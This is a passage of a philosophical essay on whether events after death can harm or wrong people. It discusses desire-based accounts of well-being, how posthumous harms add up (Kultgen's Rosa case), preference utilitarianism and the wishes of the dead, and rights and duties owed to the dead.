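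Neither poem can affect Andy in the remaining-life sense, since he no longer has any desires about them. In the whole-life sense, whichever poem the family chooses satisfies one of his desires and frustrates the other. If the two desires are equally strong, the choice makes no difference to his well-being. Yet it seems clear that the family should choose the poem he settled on. Asker gives a parallel case in which Alex wants a poem at his funeral. Boonin's distinction doesn't help there either, because it can separate old desires from new ones only while the person can still have new ones.

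Luper and Asker prefer to change the principle that links harm to desire. The principle already requires that a person wants something to be true and that an event makes it false. They add the condition that the person will not abandon the desire before the time when the thing is supposed to happen.

People abandon a desire, in this sense, when they change their minds, consciously or not. Death and sudden cognitive impairment end desires without a change of mind. So Chris, the boy and Andy abandoned their earlier wishes, while Alice's wish and Andy's wish for "On Aging" still count. Asker's idea of abandonment is broader than Parfit's because it doesn't require a new judgement about what is worthwhile, so it can deal with Parfit's lost desire to be a poet.

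Asker supports the principle by comparing desires with promises and wills. If you promise to exhibit a friend's painting "no matter what" and the friend later tells you not to bother, the promise no longer binds you. If parents replace their will, the later one counts, even if they meant the earlier one to hold under any conditions.

A case of Parfit's seems to show that wishes can still count after the person stops having them. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the poor. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise not to let him keep the land. When he inherits it, he asks her to let him keep it, and many people think she should refuse. Asker replies that they think so because the poor would benefit from the land. If he had first made her promise not to let him give the land away, and then become more generous, we would be much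 less inclined to hold him to his earlier wish.

Boonin rejected this sort of principle as ad hoc because he saw no reason why it should matter whether someone gave up a desire or lost it involuntarily. Many wishes about events after death seem to include an unspoken condition, "unless I decide otherwise". Changing your mind would cancel such a wish, but dying would not. McDaniel and Bradley's rule would then give much the same results as Luper and Asker's, without a special principle about how desires end. But this won't work for people who explicitly reject the condition. In one of Asker's examples, a Buddhist wants to remain one in old age even if she no longer wants to by then. If she becomes a Christian, only a principle that disregards abandoned desires explains why her old wish doesn't count against her conversion.

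Heathwood raises a harder problem. Suppose Brandt's son lost his wish by hitting his head rather than by changing his mind. It still seems that we can ignore the wish on his fiftieth birthday. But Asker's principle implies that staying at home harms him, for the same reason that ignoring "On Aging" would harm Andy.

The son lived for another forty-four years, during which he could have come to want the ride again but didn't, while Andy and Alice had no such opportunity. This suggests that we should ask whether someone could still have reconsidered, as well as how they lost the desire. Adding this question fits these cases, but it complicates the principle and does little to answer Boonin's charge that the principle is ad hoc.

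Douglas Portmore, who thinks no plausible desire theory allows for posthumous harm, has two other objections. Suppose Alex keeps switching between the two poems, and would have switched again if he had lived a little longer. It seems arbitrary that the poem he happened to prefer when he died should be the one that counts. Portmore also objects that the principle ignores how strong desires are and how long people have them. If someone works towards a goal for years and then abandons it because of a sudden infatuation, it is hard to believe that the goal's failure can't harm them at all.

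Asker replies that the principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so it doesn't imply that frustrating an abandoned desire is harmless. To exclude the infatuation and Alex's last-minute preference, defenders can add a fourth condition that the desire be long-standing and stable. Asker aims only to show that some posthumous harms exist, so a principle that covers clear cases like Alice's is enough.

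This is a fair defence of the claim that posthumous harm exists, but it weakens what Asker says about Andy. If a condition that is only sufficient leaves open whether ignoring "Still I Rise" also harmed him, it can't show that "On Aging" was better for him overall. To judge that, his family would need to know which desires don't count, as well as some that do.

### Harms that are already in the past

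Heathwood suggests that frustrating an old desire may harm the person, but that the harm no longer matters. He bases this on Parfit's observation that we care more about future pain than past pain. In Parfit's example, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either you had a ten-hour operation yesterday, in agony throughout, or you will have a painful one-hour operation later today, which you will also forget. Most people would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, though this means more suffering in their life as a whole.

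If a frustrated desire harms people when they have it, and we may disregard past harms, then the son can admit that staying at home was bad for him at six and still have no reason to ride the roller coaster. But Heathwood warns that defenders of posthumous harm may gain little from this reply, because Alice's harm was also in the past when Ted was deciding what to do with the ashes. He could admit that he was about to harm her and then ignore it.

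There are several ways to avoid this result. Heathwood notes that even if patients may prefer their pain to be in the past, it is debatable whether other people should share that preference on their behalf. Past harms might also matter less than future ones but still matter somewhat. And a bias towards the future may be reasonable for pain but not for harms that nobody feels.

Parfit's description of the bias supports this last reply. He says that it applies most clearly to events that are in themselves pleasant or painful, and not to events that give us pride or shame. If Kagan's deceived businessman learned the truth at the end of his life, he would get little comfort from hearing that most of the deceit was already over. The failure of a life's work seems closer to this than to a painful operation. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he also said he was inclined to accept a view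 of time that supports caring equally about past and future experiences, so he didn't think the bias was clearly justified even for pain.

The two cases also differ because Ted's choice determines whether Alice had a frustrated wish, while nothing the patient does now will determine whether there was an operation yesterday. The patient's indifference to pain that can't be helped is therefore little evidence about whether Ted should cause a harm he can still avoid. However, the same replies apply to the son, whose choice at fifty determines whether his childhood wish came true. If past harms matter, defenders of posthumous harm still need some other reason to disregard his wish about the roller coaster.

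### Cremation or burial

These approaches differ most clearly when someone's wishes conflict. Suppose for sixty years Ruth wants to be cremated, with a strength of 5. Five minutes before she dies, she starts wanting burial instead, with a strength of 8. Neither wish is conditional on her still having it, and her family can carry out only one. As before, a satisfied desire adds its strength to the value of her life and a frustrated one subtracts it.

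| Rule | Value of cremation | Value of burial | Better for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every desire counts once, at its strength | 5 − 8 = −3 | 8 − 5 = 3 | Burial, by 6 |
| Strength multiplied by years | About 300 | About −300 | Cremation, by about 600 |
| Strength, doubled for a desire held for sixty years | 10 − 8 = 2 | 8 − 10 = −2 | Cremation, by 4 |
| Only desires that affect her remaining life | 0 | 0 | Neither |
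| Abandoned desires drop out | −8 | 8 | Burial, by 16 |
| Abandoned desires and brief or unstable desires drop out | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Only desires she still has at the funeral (concurrentism) | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Boonin's whole-life sense of harm fits any of the first three rows, because his distinction doesn't determine how to weigh one past desire against another. If we also disregard past harms, the family has no reason based on Ruth's well-being to choose either option, whichever row of the table we accept.

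The second row gives the long-standing wish nearly four million times the weight of the final one, so Ruth's last words could never make a difference. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023), Mariqueo-Russell proposes a more moderate view, on which a desire's effect on well-being depends on its average strength and how long the person has it, but each extra year adds less than the one before. This prevents weak, long-standing desires from swamping strong, brief ones.

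The third row shows one way to apply this idea. Sixty years double a desire's weight and five minutes add almost nothing, so cremation wins by 10 to 8. But if sixty years increase the weight by only half, burial wins by 8 to 7.5. The result changes at a multiplier of 1.6, and the theory doesn't determine whether the right multiplier is higher or lower. Mariqueo-Russell leaves open whether a desire must still exist when the thing desired happens. If it must, neither burial nor cremation benefits or harms Ruth, as in the last row.

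Luper and Asker's rule favours burial by 16, and would even if Ruth had wanted cremation for six hundred years. Portmore's second objection gives us reason to distrust this result. With Asker's extra condition, neither choice counts as a harm, because Ruth abandoned one wish and had the other for only five minutes. Asker could say that the principle does not settle whether either choice harms her, since it gives only a sufficient condition, but that is little help to a family that has to choose.

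The reason Ruth came to want burial also seems to matter. Suppose that in her last minutes she returned to the religion of her childhood, which requires burial. She then did change her mind, and many people would think her family should bury her. Now suppose instead that she was confused by a high fever. A sudden impairment isn't a change of mind in Asker's sense, so Ruth never abandoned her wish for cremation. We could also disregard her wish for burial because it came from a suspect process. The same approach then favours cremation by 10. So before applying the rule, Ruth's family would have to decide whether in her last five minutes she changed her mind or only had an interruption in the wish she'd held for sixty years.

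## How much can events after death matter?

Ruth's family had to choose between two of her wishes, so they only needed to know which counted for more. It is harder to weigh a dead person's wish against the rest of that person's life, or against what living people want. Even if Ted harmed Alice, the harm could be enormous or trivial.

Kultgen argues that if events after death can harm people at all, then enough small harms of this kind can turn an excellent life into one not worth living. He finds this so hard to believe that he rejects posthumous harm.

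### Rosa and the cult

Kultgen imagines Rosa, who achieves everything she set out to do and dies contented at a hundred. Her only wish about what happens after her death is a weak one, that people say only good things whenever they speak of her. Nearly everyone soon forgets her, except some neighbours who think she was the Antichrist. They start a cult whose daily observances consist of speaking ill of her, and it lasts for thousands of years. Nobody ever says anything good about her, so no benefits offset the harms.

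Suppose Rosa's life was worth 1,000 to her when she died, and each slander takes away 0.01. After n slanders:

value of Rosa's life = 1,000 − 0.01n

The total reaches zero after 100,000 slanders, which at one a day takes about 274 years. After a thousand years it is −2,650. If each slander did less harm, the total would still reach zero, but later.

The timing of the harm makes little difference. If it occurs at the time of the desire, Rosa's life stops being worth living when she forms her weak wish, which Kultgen finds no easier to accept. He calls the result "Posthumous Repugnancy", after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Some philosophers accept Parfit's conclusion because it follows from claims that are very hard to deny. Kultgen sees no such reason to accept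 the result about Rosa, since we can avoid it by rejecting the idea of posthumous harm, which was already controversial.

Kultgen supports this with the case of Will, who has had a wonderful life and is a few hours from death. Someone tells him that small posthumous harms sometimes add up to make a life like his not worth living. Kultgen thinks Will couldn't reasonably fear this, whereas a thirty-year-old could reasonably fear that the next seventy years will go that badly. But hardly anyone attracts a cult that lasts for centuries, so Will's fear may be unreasonable for the same reason as a fear of meteorites, which is that the harm is very unlikely.

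Kultgen also imagines telling Rosa about the cult on her thirtieth birthday. If the slanders would outweigh everything good in her life, and dying at thirty would prevent them, she would be better off missing the seventy excellent years ahead of her. That is absurd, and the absurdity doesn't come from the slanders being improbable, because in this story she knows what will happen. She could try to stop caring what the neighbours say, since on Luper and Asker's principle a wish she had abandoned wouldn't count. But that doesn't make it any more believable that the slanders would outweigh everything good in her life if she kept caring.

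The same arithmetic can also improve a life, as in the case of Van Gogh from Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016). Suppose Van Gogh's life was worth −200 to him and each later admirer adds 0.01. Then 20,000 admirers bring the total to zero, and another 100,000 make his life as good as Rosa's was when she died. This seems wrong, because we still think his life was sad. Kultgen notes the possible reply that Van Gogh may have wanted success in his lifetime and not fame after it. This reply doesn't work for Rosa, because the example specifies what she wanted.

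However, the problem may come from adding up the harms rather than from Rosa's death. Suppose that at a hundred she falls into a dreamless sleep and lives for another thousand years while the cult slanders her. Anyone who thinks that deceit harmed Kagan's businessman, and that such harms add up without limit, has to say that these slanders also make her life not worth living. Denying posthumous harm doesn't avoid this result, because she is still alive. Kultgen could avoid it by denying all unfelt harm, but then he would have to accept that the deceit didn't harm the businessman.

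### Limiting the total

One way to stop the total from growing is to say that a desire can be frustrated only once. On this view, the first insult frustrated Rosa's wish, and the others added nothing. Kultgen tests this with two men, Michael and Dwight, who for five years have an equally strong desire for their partners to be faithful. Michael's partner kisses someone else once. Dwight's partner has a long affair and is unfaithful fifty times. Neither man finds out or feels any effect. If people can be harmed without feeling it, Dwight was surely harmed more.

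We could explain the difference by saying that the affair frustrated Dwight's desire fifty times, or frustrated it to a greater degree, or frustrated many similar desires. Kultgen argues that each explanation also lets the harm to Rosa grow. But a desire can be frustrated to an ever greater degree while the total harm stays limited, just as a glass can get fuller without holding an unlimited amount of water. So his argument shows that insults after the first can add to the harm, but not that the total has no limit.

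Another reply is that felt goods always outrank unfelt ones. Parfit compared a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes, and thought that no amount of the drab life could be as good for him as the century. Similarly, perhaps no number of slanders could outweigh what Rosa enjoyed. Kultgen objects that this strict ranking would make three seconds of ecstasy better than twenty drab but pleasant years. It would also make the slightest harm during life worse than any amount of posthumous harm. For example, if signing the papers mildly inconvenienced an executor, the dead person's well-being would never be a good enough reason to carry out the will.

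Perhaps we can't compare felt and unfelt goods, so we can't subtract the slanders from the felt goods in her life. Kultgen replies that the slanders can still be added together and might be enough to make her life not worth living. That doesn't follow, because if felt and unfelt goods can't be compared, we can't say how the slanders affect the value of her life as a whole. A better objection is that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone who gives up holidays to pay for a grave by the sea is trading pleasures for something they will never experience.

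The remaining possibilities are that each slander harms Rosa less than the one before, or that the total harm has a ceiling. If each slander counts 0.01% less than the previous one, the total approaches 100 and her life remains worth about 900. But the total stays limited only if the harms shrink fast enough. If the second slander counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total would grow without limit, though too slowly for any cult to ruin her life.

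Kultgen objects with the example of a salesman who moves to a new region every three months for thirty years. An enemy follows him and secretly slanders him in each one. The salesman cares about his reputation just as much throughout, and the slanders differ only in their place in the series. There seems to be no reason why the hundredth should harm him less than the first, or why the harm should stop after some particular number.

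This objection is strong for the salesman, who has a new set of friends in each region and presumably wants the good opinion of each set. It is weaker for Rosa, whose single wish is that people say only good things about her. A boxer who wants to retire undefeated loses more from the first defeat than from the fifth, even if the defeats are exactly alike. How much an event matters depends on what it does to the thing the person wanted, and this can depend on what has already happened.

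### What Rosa would give up

As Kultgen explains, Boonin weighs felt and unfelt harms by how strongly a person wants to avoid them, so an unfelt harm that someone wants to avoid twice as much as a felt one is twice as bad for them. Suppose Alice would have put up with two days of toothache, but not three, to make sure that her ashes reached the mountain. Then what Ted did was about as bad for her as two to three days of toothache. Boonin also considered a strict ranking of the two kinds of harm and the view that they are incomparable, but rejected both.

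Kultgen points out that this scale is compatible with his result, because the small weights of the slanders could add up. But the scale doesn't require us to add them, because we can also ask how much Rosa wants to avoid the whole series. She might give up a good week of her life to prevent a thousand years of slander, but not much more, since her wish is weak. With a hundred years of life valued at 1,000, a week is worth about 0.2. So the slanders together lower the value of her life by about 0.2, rather than the 3,650 we get by adding their weights.

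Asking about the whole series seems right, because Rosa's wish concerned everything people would ever say about her. It also answers Kultgen's objection to a ceiling, because the change during the series is in how much Rosa minds one more slander. Dwight would presumably give up more to prevent a long affair than to prevent a single kiss, so the same method explains why he was worse off than Michael.

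Bramble considers the possibility that events after death are only ever slightly good or bad for people, but he can't think of a principled reason why they should be. Boonin's scale gives a reason for Rosa and people like her, who care much more about their lives than about what follows, but not for everybody. If Van Gogh would have accepted all his misery in return for lasting fame, the scale implies that the fame was as good for him as the misery was bad. Some people will think this simply repeats Bramble's objection, while others will think that a man who wanted fame that much did get something of great value.

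Aristotle's view is more general. As Heathwood describes it, events after death harm us much less than similar events during our lives. Aristotle thought them too weak to make a happy person unhappy or an unhappy one happy. That would protect Rosa's life, provided that the harms stay slight when added up. But McMahan's island case makes it hard to justify discounting events merely because they come after death. In that case, the collapse of a man's life's work seems about as bad for him whether it happens just before or just after he dies. Boonin's scale needs no such discount, because the man cared about his work equally in both versions.

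The table shows what Rosa's life is worth after a thousand years of daily slander on each approach.

| How the slanders count | Value of Rosa's life | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts equally | −2,650 | Tiny harms ruin an excellent life |
| Only the first counts | 999.99 | Dwight suffers no more than Michael |
| Felt goods always outrank them | Still excellent | The slightest pain outweighs any posthumous harm |
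| We can't compare them with felt goods | No total | We can't weigh a grave by the sea against a holiday |
| Each counts 0.01% less than the last | About 900 | Identical slanders do different amounts of harm |
| The total can't exceed 50 | 950 | The ceiling seems arbitrary |
| They count for what Rosa would give up to prevent them all | About 999.8 | The whole harm is less than the sum of its parts |

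The last approach seems the best way to accept that events after death can harm someone without letting those harms outweigh everything in their life, but it has other weaknesses. People are bad at imagining large numbers, so Rosa might give up the same week to prevent ten years of slander as to prevent ten thousand. Her answer might then reflect a failure of imagination rather than how bad the slanders are for her.

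People's preferences can also be extreme. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes someone who would not accept any amount of pleasure in return for an insult to her reputation. On Boonin's scale, one insult after her death could outweigh everything good in her life. Tomasik discusses a similar case, in which someone refuses a second of torture in exchange for eternal bliss, and suggests treating the preference as extremely strong but finite. That prevents infinite harms, but it means we no longer take people's own trade-offs at face value.

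### How many votes the dead would have

Even if there is a limit to how much events after death can affect one life, their effects could add up across many lives. Preference utilitarians hold that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, weighting each by its strength. If the preferences of the dead count in the same way, they could outweigh those of the living, because far more people have died than are alive now.

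The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born, of whom nearly 7% were alive in 2022. That leaves about 109 billion dead, almost 14 for each living person. The estimate is rough because there are no population data for more than 99% of human history. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gets about 93 billion by starting the count 50,000 years ago instead of about 190,000, and over 140 billion by applying a cruder method to the same figures. These totals imply between 10 and 16 dead people for each living one.

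Many of the dead never had any wishes about the distant future. The Population Reference Bureau puts life expectancy at birth at only about ten years for most of human history, so a large share of people must have died as small children. But even among people who reached 65, the dead outnumber the living by more than nine to one. According to Scientific American, a team led by the demographer Miguel Sánchez-Romero calculated that between 5.5% and 9.5% of everyone who ever reached that age is alive today.

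Suppose all 109 billion dead people wanted some old custom to survive, with a strength of 1, and all 8 billion living people want to abandon it, with a strength of 10. Adding up the strengths, the dead win by 109 billion to 80 billion. In general, the dead would outweigh the living on any question where their average wish was more than about 7% as strong as the average living person's.

*What we owe the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, argues that we owe something to the wishes of people in the past. Honoring those wishes could have unpleasant results. One commenter on the post replies that many of our ancestors would have hated today's tolerance of homosexuality.

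These totals exaggerate the problem. Most of what the dead wanted was for their own time, such as food, safety and healthy children, and nothing we do now can affect whether they got it. They also disagreed with one another, so the preferences of people who wanted their own religion to prevail would largely cancel out. And most of them never thought about the questions we face. Tomasik distinguishes active preferences, which a person is currently feeling, from passive ones, which they may never think about. If only preferences that people once actively had count, medieval farmers have no preferences about nuclear power that we need to consider.

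Restricting well-being to desires about one's own life, as Parfit's Success Theory does, removes many more votes. It protects the living from the moral opinions of the dead while still allowing that Ted harmed Alice. But it has the same problem we saw in the case of the mother of the sick child.

### How preference utilitarians treat past desires

The preference utilitarian R. M. Hare thought that moral judgements require us to put ourselves in the place of everyone they affect and take on their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that it is unclear which preferences this includes. Cheops, the Egyptian king, wanted a big funeral. If we take on all his preferences, we also have to take on any he had about his neighbours' diets. If we take on only his preferences about his own experiences, his wish for a big funeral doesn't count. A third option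 is to take on his preferences about himself, which would include the funeral but not the diets. Hare left the question as "unfinished business". This is a problem for him because he wanted to derive his theory from the logic of moral language, which doesn't seem to tell us which option to choose.

In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether we should always, sometimes or never give past desires about the present the same weight as present desires, and finds a problem with each answer.

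We could justify never counting the desires of the dead by valuing only the pleasure people feel when they experience getting what they want. Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests that Hare accepted something like this in a 1989 reply to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. But then, if someone wants rhinos to survive and never hears that the last one has died, its death wouldn't matter for them. A parent may want their daughters to be happy whether or not the parent ever knows, but this wish would count only if its fulfilment brought the parent pleasure. So a theory that excludes the desires of the dead also excludes much of what living people care about.

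If we always give past desires the same weight as present ones, we may have to satisfy them even when doing so is worse for the living. In one of Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples, Tom doesn't mind whether he sells the house where he and his sister grew up. She once strongly opposed selling it but now mildly wants to. If both of her desires count at full strength, Tom should keep the house. The example isn't a serious problem for Luper and Asker, because they disregard desires that a person has abandoned, as Tom's sister has.

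Rønnow-Rasmussen's other example is harder for Luper and Asker. Suppose we had to choose which of two worlds will continue to exist. One contains people whose desires for pleasant experiences are satisfied. The other contains no people, only the things that dead people wanted to exist. If the desires of the dead were strong enough in total, we would have to choose the world without people. These desires ended because people died, not because they changed their minds, so Luper and Asker's rule doesn't exclude them.

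The remaining possibility is to give some past desires less weight. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, which lets us exclude a few past desires, but not deathbed wishes. We could also say that satisfying past desires has value only when it doesn't frustrate present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that if something is good in itself, its value shouldn't depend on what it competes with. He thinks we might do better to treat the satisfaction of different desires as different kinds of value and judge each on its merits, but this means giving up the single scale that utilitarians use. He concludes that preference utilitarians have a serious unsolved problem.

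Rabinowicz suggested that utilitarian concern for others extends our concern for ourselves. If we care mainly about our own futures, perhaps utilitarians should care mainly about the future too. But he also asked why we shouldn't put ourselves in the place of people in the past. Krister Bykvist argues that preference utilitarians can solve the problem without excluding desires just because they are past. Concurrentism would be one such rule, because it also disregards living people's desires about times when they no longer have those desires. Its drawback is that it implies neither Alice nor Clyfford Still gained or lost anything after death.

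Peter Singer used to be a prominent preference utilitarian. Tomasik connects this with Singer's view that killing people painlessly is wrong, even if they never realise it is happening, because they want to go on living. Singer later moved towards Henry Sidgwick's hedonism, on which only conscious experiences matter. He can still object to killing because it deprives people of good experiences, but he no longer has a reason based on well-being to count the wishes of the dead.

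Tomasik himself leans the other way. He imagines a grandfather whose dying wish, which only you hear, is to leave his fortune to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, you will legally inherit some of the money and could donate it to important charities. Tomasik has instrumental reasons for honouring the wish, such as the benefits of honesty and of a culture that respects dying wishes. He is also inclined to think, though he isn't certain, that ignoring the wish would be bad because the grandfather wanted something to happen in the world.

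Even if he is right and the wish counts at full strength, it is one man's wish against the needs of everyone the money could help, so a preference utilitarian might count it and still give the money to the charities. Someone who isn't a utilitarian can hold that the grandfather would be harmed without adding that harm and strangers' interests into one total. But they need some other account of how much we should do for the dead, and of whether ignoring his wish would wrong him.

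## Can the dead be harmed or wronged without a frustrated desire?

If you kept quiet about the grandfather's dying wish, you might feel that you had wronged him even if you doubted that a frustrated wish could make his life go worse. This is common. As Heathwood notes, people find it easier to believe that we can wrong the dead, for example by slandering them or breaking a deathbed promise, than that we can harm them. Feinberg and others have used this belief to argue for posthumous harm:

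1. We have reason not to do certain things because they would harm a dead person.
2. If so, it is possible to harm a dead person.
3. Therefore, it is possible to harm a dead person.

The argument depends on its first step. We seem to have a reason to respect Alice's wishes that concerns Alice herself, and harm looks like the natural explanation. But the explanation might instead be that Ted violated a right of hers, broke a promise, or disposed of her property without her consent, none of which need imply that he harmed her.

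Someone who finds posthumous harm incredible can also reverse the argument. If only harm could give us a reason to respect Alice's wishes for her own sake, and nothing can harm her now, then we have no such reason. Both versions assume that only harm could explain the reason, so neither is very convincing until we have considered the alternatives. Some people may also resist the idea of posthumous harm partly because they doubt desire theories. If so, it matters whether events after death could harm people in some way other than by frustrating their desires.

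### Dishonour and degradation

Aristotle's examples of good and evil for the dead were honour, dishonour, and the good or bad fortunes of their children and descendants. He didn't say that these are good or bad only for people who care about them. Suppose a father quarrels with his son and dies indifferent to what becomes of him. If the son is later ruined, someone who takes Aristotle's list at face value has reason to think this is bad for the father, but a desire theorist doesn't.

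Kant claimed that if anyone spread a false and damaging story about him a century later, this would injure him "right now". Scarre's *Speaking of the Dead* gives the example of Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* (1979), which falsely portrays the composer Antonio Salieri as Mozart's jealous murderer. Salieri probably had no wishes about what twentieth-century theatregoers would think of him, so a frustrated desire can't easily explain any harm to him. On Kant's view, a lie like this wrongs the dead, but a well-founded accusation does not.

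Kant called it "as strange as it is undeniable" that moral commands extend beyond the end of life, but he didn't try to explain how they could. Scarre finds two ideas in the passage. One is that we should praise and blame people accurately because moral judgements are worth getting right. The other is that we owe justice to the dead themselves. The first idea is enough to condemn the lie about Salieri, even if no one can harm or wrong him. Kant gives little reason to accept the second idea unless we already do.

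In *Welfare and Harm After Death*, Levenbook (2013) compares a living victim with a dead one. As Heathwood describes the cases, someone sexually abuses a woman in a coma. Levenbook thinks this degrades her and that being degraded is bad in itself for a person, even if she never feels its effects. On this argument, someone who abuses a corpse in the same way also degrades the person whose corpse it is. The victim in the second case is the person who died, so the argument is compatible with the view in *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* that a corpse is a mere thing, which nobody can harm or wrong.

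The obvious difference is that the woman in the coma still exists. Levenbook replies that some facts about people have "residual boundaries", meaning that they can hold because of events after those people are gone. For example, when a living person has a right, that settles which acts by others would respect it and which would violate it, and some of those acts may come after the person's death. If being degraded works in the same way, an act after someone's death can make it true that the person was degraded. Levenbook admits in *Welfare and Harm After Death* that this case for posthumous harm is incomplete, because it establishes only what many people regard as a necessary condition.

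Levenbook also tries to avoid the question of when the harm occurs, but Heathwood thinks that any defence of posthumous harm has to face it. The question is harder to answer without appealing to desires. A desire theorist can say that the harm Ted did to Alice occurred while she had her wish. If mockery after death is bad even for people who never cared about being mocked, there is no such period, and the remaining option may be to say that the harm has no date.

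The two cases don't clearly separate degradation from frustrated desire either. Almost any woman would have wanted, before her coma, not to have her body treated this way, and she would want the same for her corpse. A better test is someone who didn't mind how his body was treated. Diogenes the Cynic is said to have asked his friends to leave his body unburied for the animals. If they did, it seems odd to say that they degraded him, though doing the same to someone else's body might be a terrible insult. So what the person wanted seems to affect whether the treatment is degrading.

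Peter Railton's objection to objective theories of well-being helps to explain this. He held that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive or compelling, "at least if he were rational and aware". Otherwise, he thought, our idea of that person's good would be "intolerably alienated". Similarly, it is hard to believe that a dishonour is bad for people who would not mind it even if they knew all about it.

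But Railton's condition concerns how people would respond if they were aware, so it doesn't rule out every harm of this kind. The woman in the coma would be appalled if she knew. Salieri would presumably have hated *Amadeus*, though he never had a wish about it. An account that counts dishonours as harms only if the person would have minded them can include both cases and exclude Diogenes's. It doesn't require an actual desire, but it is closer to a desire theory than Aristotle's list was.

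Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, accepts that events after death can't affect a person's well-being, which he limits to moment-to-moment experience, but argues that they can still damage the person's life as a whole. In an example from David Velleman, one person rises from poverty to success and another declines from early success to an unhappy old age. The first life seems better even if both contain the same amount of happiness, so the value of a life isn't just the sum of its moments. Dees compares a life to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, which a man damaged with a hammer in 1972, over 400 years after the sculptor's death.

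The comparison raises the same doubt as Belliotti's idea that a person's biography continues after death. Damage to the *Pietà* isn't obviously damage to Michelangelo. Dees says that he had an interest in the statue because he had put so much of himself into it, which is plausible. But that makes the harm depend on what Michelangelo cared about and worked for, much as the accounts based on aims do.

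### Wronging someone without harming them

Living people can be harmed without being wronged, or wronged without being harmed. Ott points out in Philosophy Now that if we harm people whenever we act against their interests, then teachers harm students by grading them fairly, which would be harm without a wrong. Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, gives an example of a wrong without harm. You promise to meet a friend at a bar and don't turn up, so your friend goes home early and gets a lot of work done the next day. Breaking the promise may have left them better off overall, but it still wronged them.

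Perhaps we can wrong the dead without harming them. Chan (2023) describes Boonin's view as the Posthumous Wrongs Thesis, which ties the wrong to making the person's life go worse. Ernest Partridge separated wrong from harm in a 1981 paper. He agreed with Feinberg that there is no important difference between libelling the dead and libelling living people who never feel any effect, but he concluded that neither libel harms its victim, though both are wrong.

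Partridge's explanation starts from the fact that people can care about what happens after they die. They therefore want wills and promises to bind those who outlive them, and each generation has reason to honour the last one's arrangements because it wants later generations to honour its own. In his example, if Alfred Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals, nothing in Nobel's life would have been different. But if families regularly did this, Nobel might never have tried to establish the prizes.

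This gives us a duty concerning Nobel, but not clearly a duty to him. Bowen explains the difference with animals. Even if animals have no rights, you may have a duty not to hurt them, owed either to their owner or to nobody in particular. If Ted owed it to Alice to climb the mountain, he wronged her by not climbing it, and her friends could resent it on her behalf. If he owed the duty to nobody, he acted wrongly but didn't wrong her.

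Whether the dead can have rights depends partly on what a right is. On the will theory, having a right means having some control over another person's duty, such as the power to waive it. The dead can't waive anything, so it is hard to explain how they could have rights on this theory. On the interest theory, rights protect the interests of those who hold them. Bowen argues that the dead have interests for much the same reason that the living do. That allows for posthumous rights, but it raises again the dispute about whether events after death can be good or bad for anyone.

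Matthew Kramer's version of the interest theory depends less on Alice's own interests, because its test is whether a duty protects something that is typically beneficial for a being of that kind. This would explain the promise at the bar, since people usually benefit when others keep promises to them. But Bowen asks why, if a typical person's interests settle the matter, breaking the promise should wrong this particular friend.

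Levenbook's point about rights may be more useful here. Ted could keep his promise only after Alice had died, so any right it gave her was about what he would do then. Critics can still apply the existence requirement to wrongs as well as harms, and insist that nobody can violate the rights of a person who no longer exists. The natural reply is that Ted wronged the living woman to whom he made the promise, just as posthumous harm, on the antemortem view, is harm to the person while alive.

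We also need to know why Ted's promise to Alice still binds him after her death. Philosophers have based the duty to keep a promise on the other person's authority to insist on it, on trust, on the assurance the promise gives, and on the plans people make in reliance on it. Alice can no longer insist that Ted keep his promise, and she had his assurance for as long as it could be of use to her. Her trust is the most plausible basis, because it seems possible to betray the trust of someone who has died. But anyone who doubts that we can wrong the dead will also doubt that we can betray their trust.

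De Baets (2023), in *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, argues that the dead have no rights and that, strictly speaking, we can't harm or benefit them. But they were once human beings, and he thinks this gives all of them a "posthumous dignity" that everyone alive has a duty to respect. Only some people, such as relatives, executors and public officials, also have a duty to protect the dead. Duties concerning the body hardly fade with time, and people treat even prehistoric skeletons with respect, but duties concerning reputation and legacy gradually weaken. Scarre disagrees about reputation, and thinks it is just as wrong to slander Cleopatra as Diana, Princess of Wales.

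De Baets's evidence for the dignity of the dead is that nearly every society respects its dead and is outraged when someone desecrates a grave. This shows that people care about the dead, but grief and concern for their own burial could explain much of that care. Charles Foster instead bases the dignity of the dead on their flourishing. According to *How to conceive the dignity of the dead*, he argues partly that people wish to survive their deaths and that disregarding this wish impairs their flourishing, so he still relies on a frustrated desire.

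### Duties only to the living

James Stacey Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012), denies that we can harm, benefit or wrong the dead. As Olick (2013) explains in a review of the book, Taylor is a hedonist about well-being. To account for the feeling that something bad happens to people when their projects fail after they die, Taylor distinguishes harm *to* a person from harm *for* a person. Something is a harm to you if it makes your experiences worse, and a harm for you if it thwarts your interests. If Clyfford Still's museum had never opened, that would have been a harm for him, because he valued the project for its own sake, but his life would have gone no worse. Olick suspects there is no real difference between the two kinds of harm.

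If Taylor is right that nobody can harm or wrong the dead, the case for presuming that dead patients consented to donate their organs becomes stronger. Many people think doctors should presume refusal unless there is evidence of consent, because taking organs from someone who had refused is worse than failing to take them from someone who was willing. On Taylor's view that reason disappears, while another patient may still die if doctors don't take the organs. Taylor reasons similarly about research on the dead and about using their sperm or eggs to have children.

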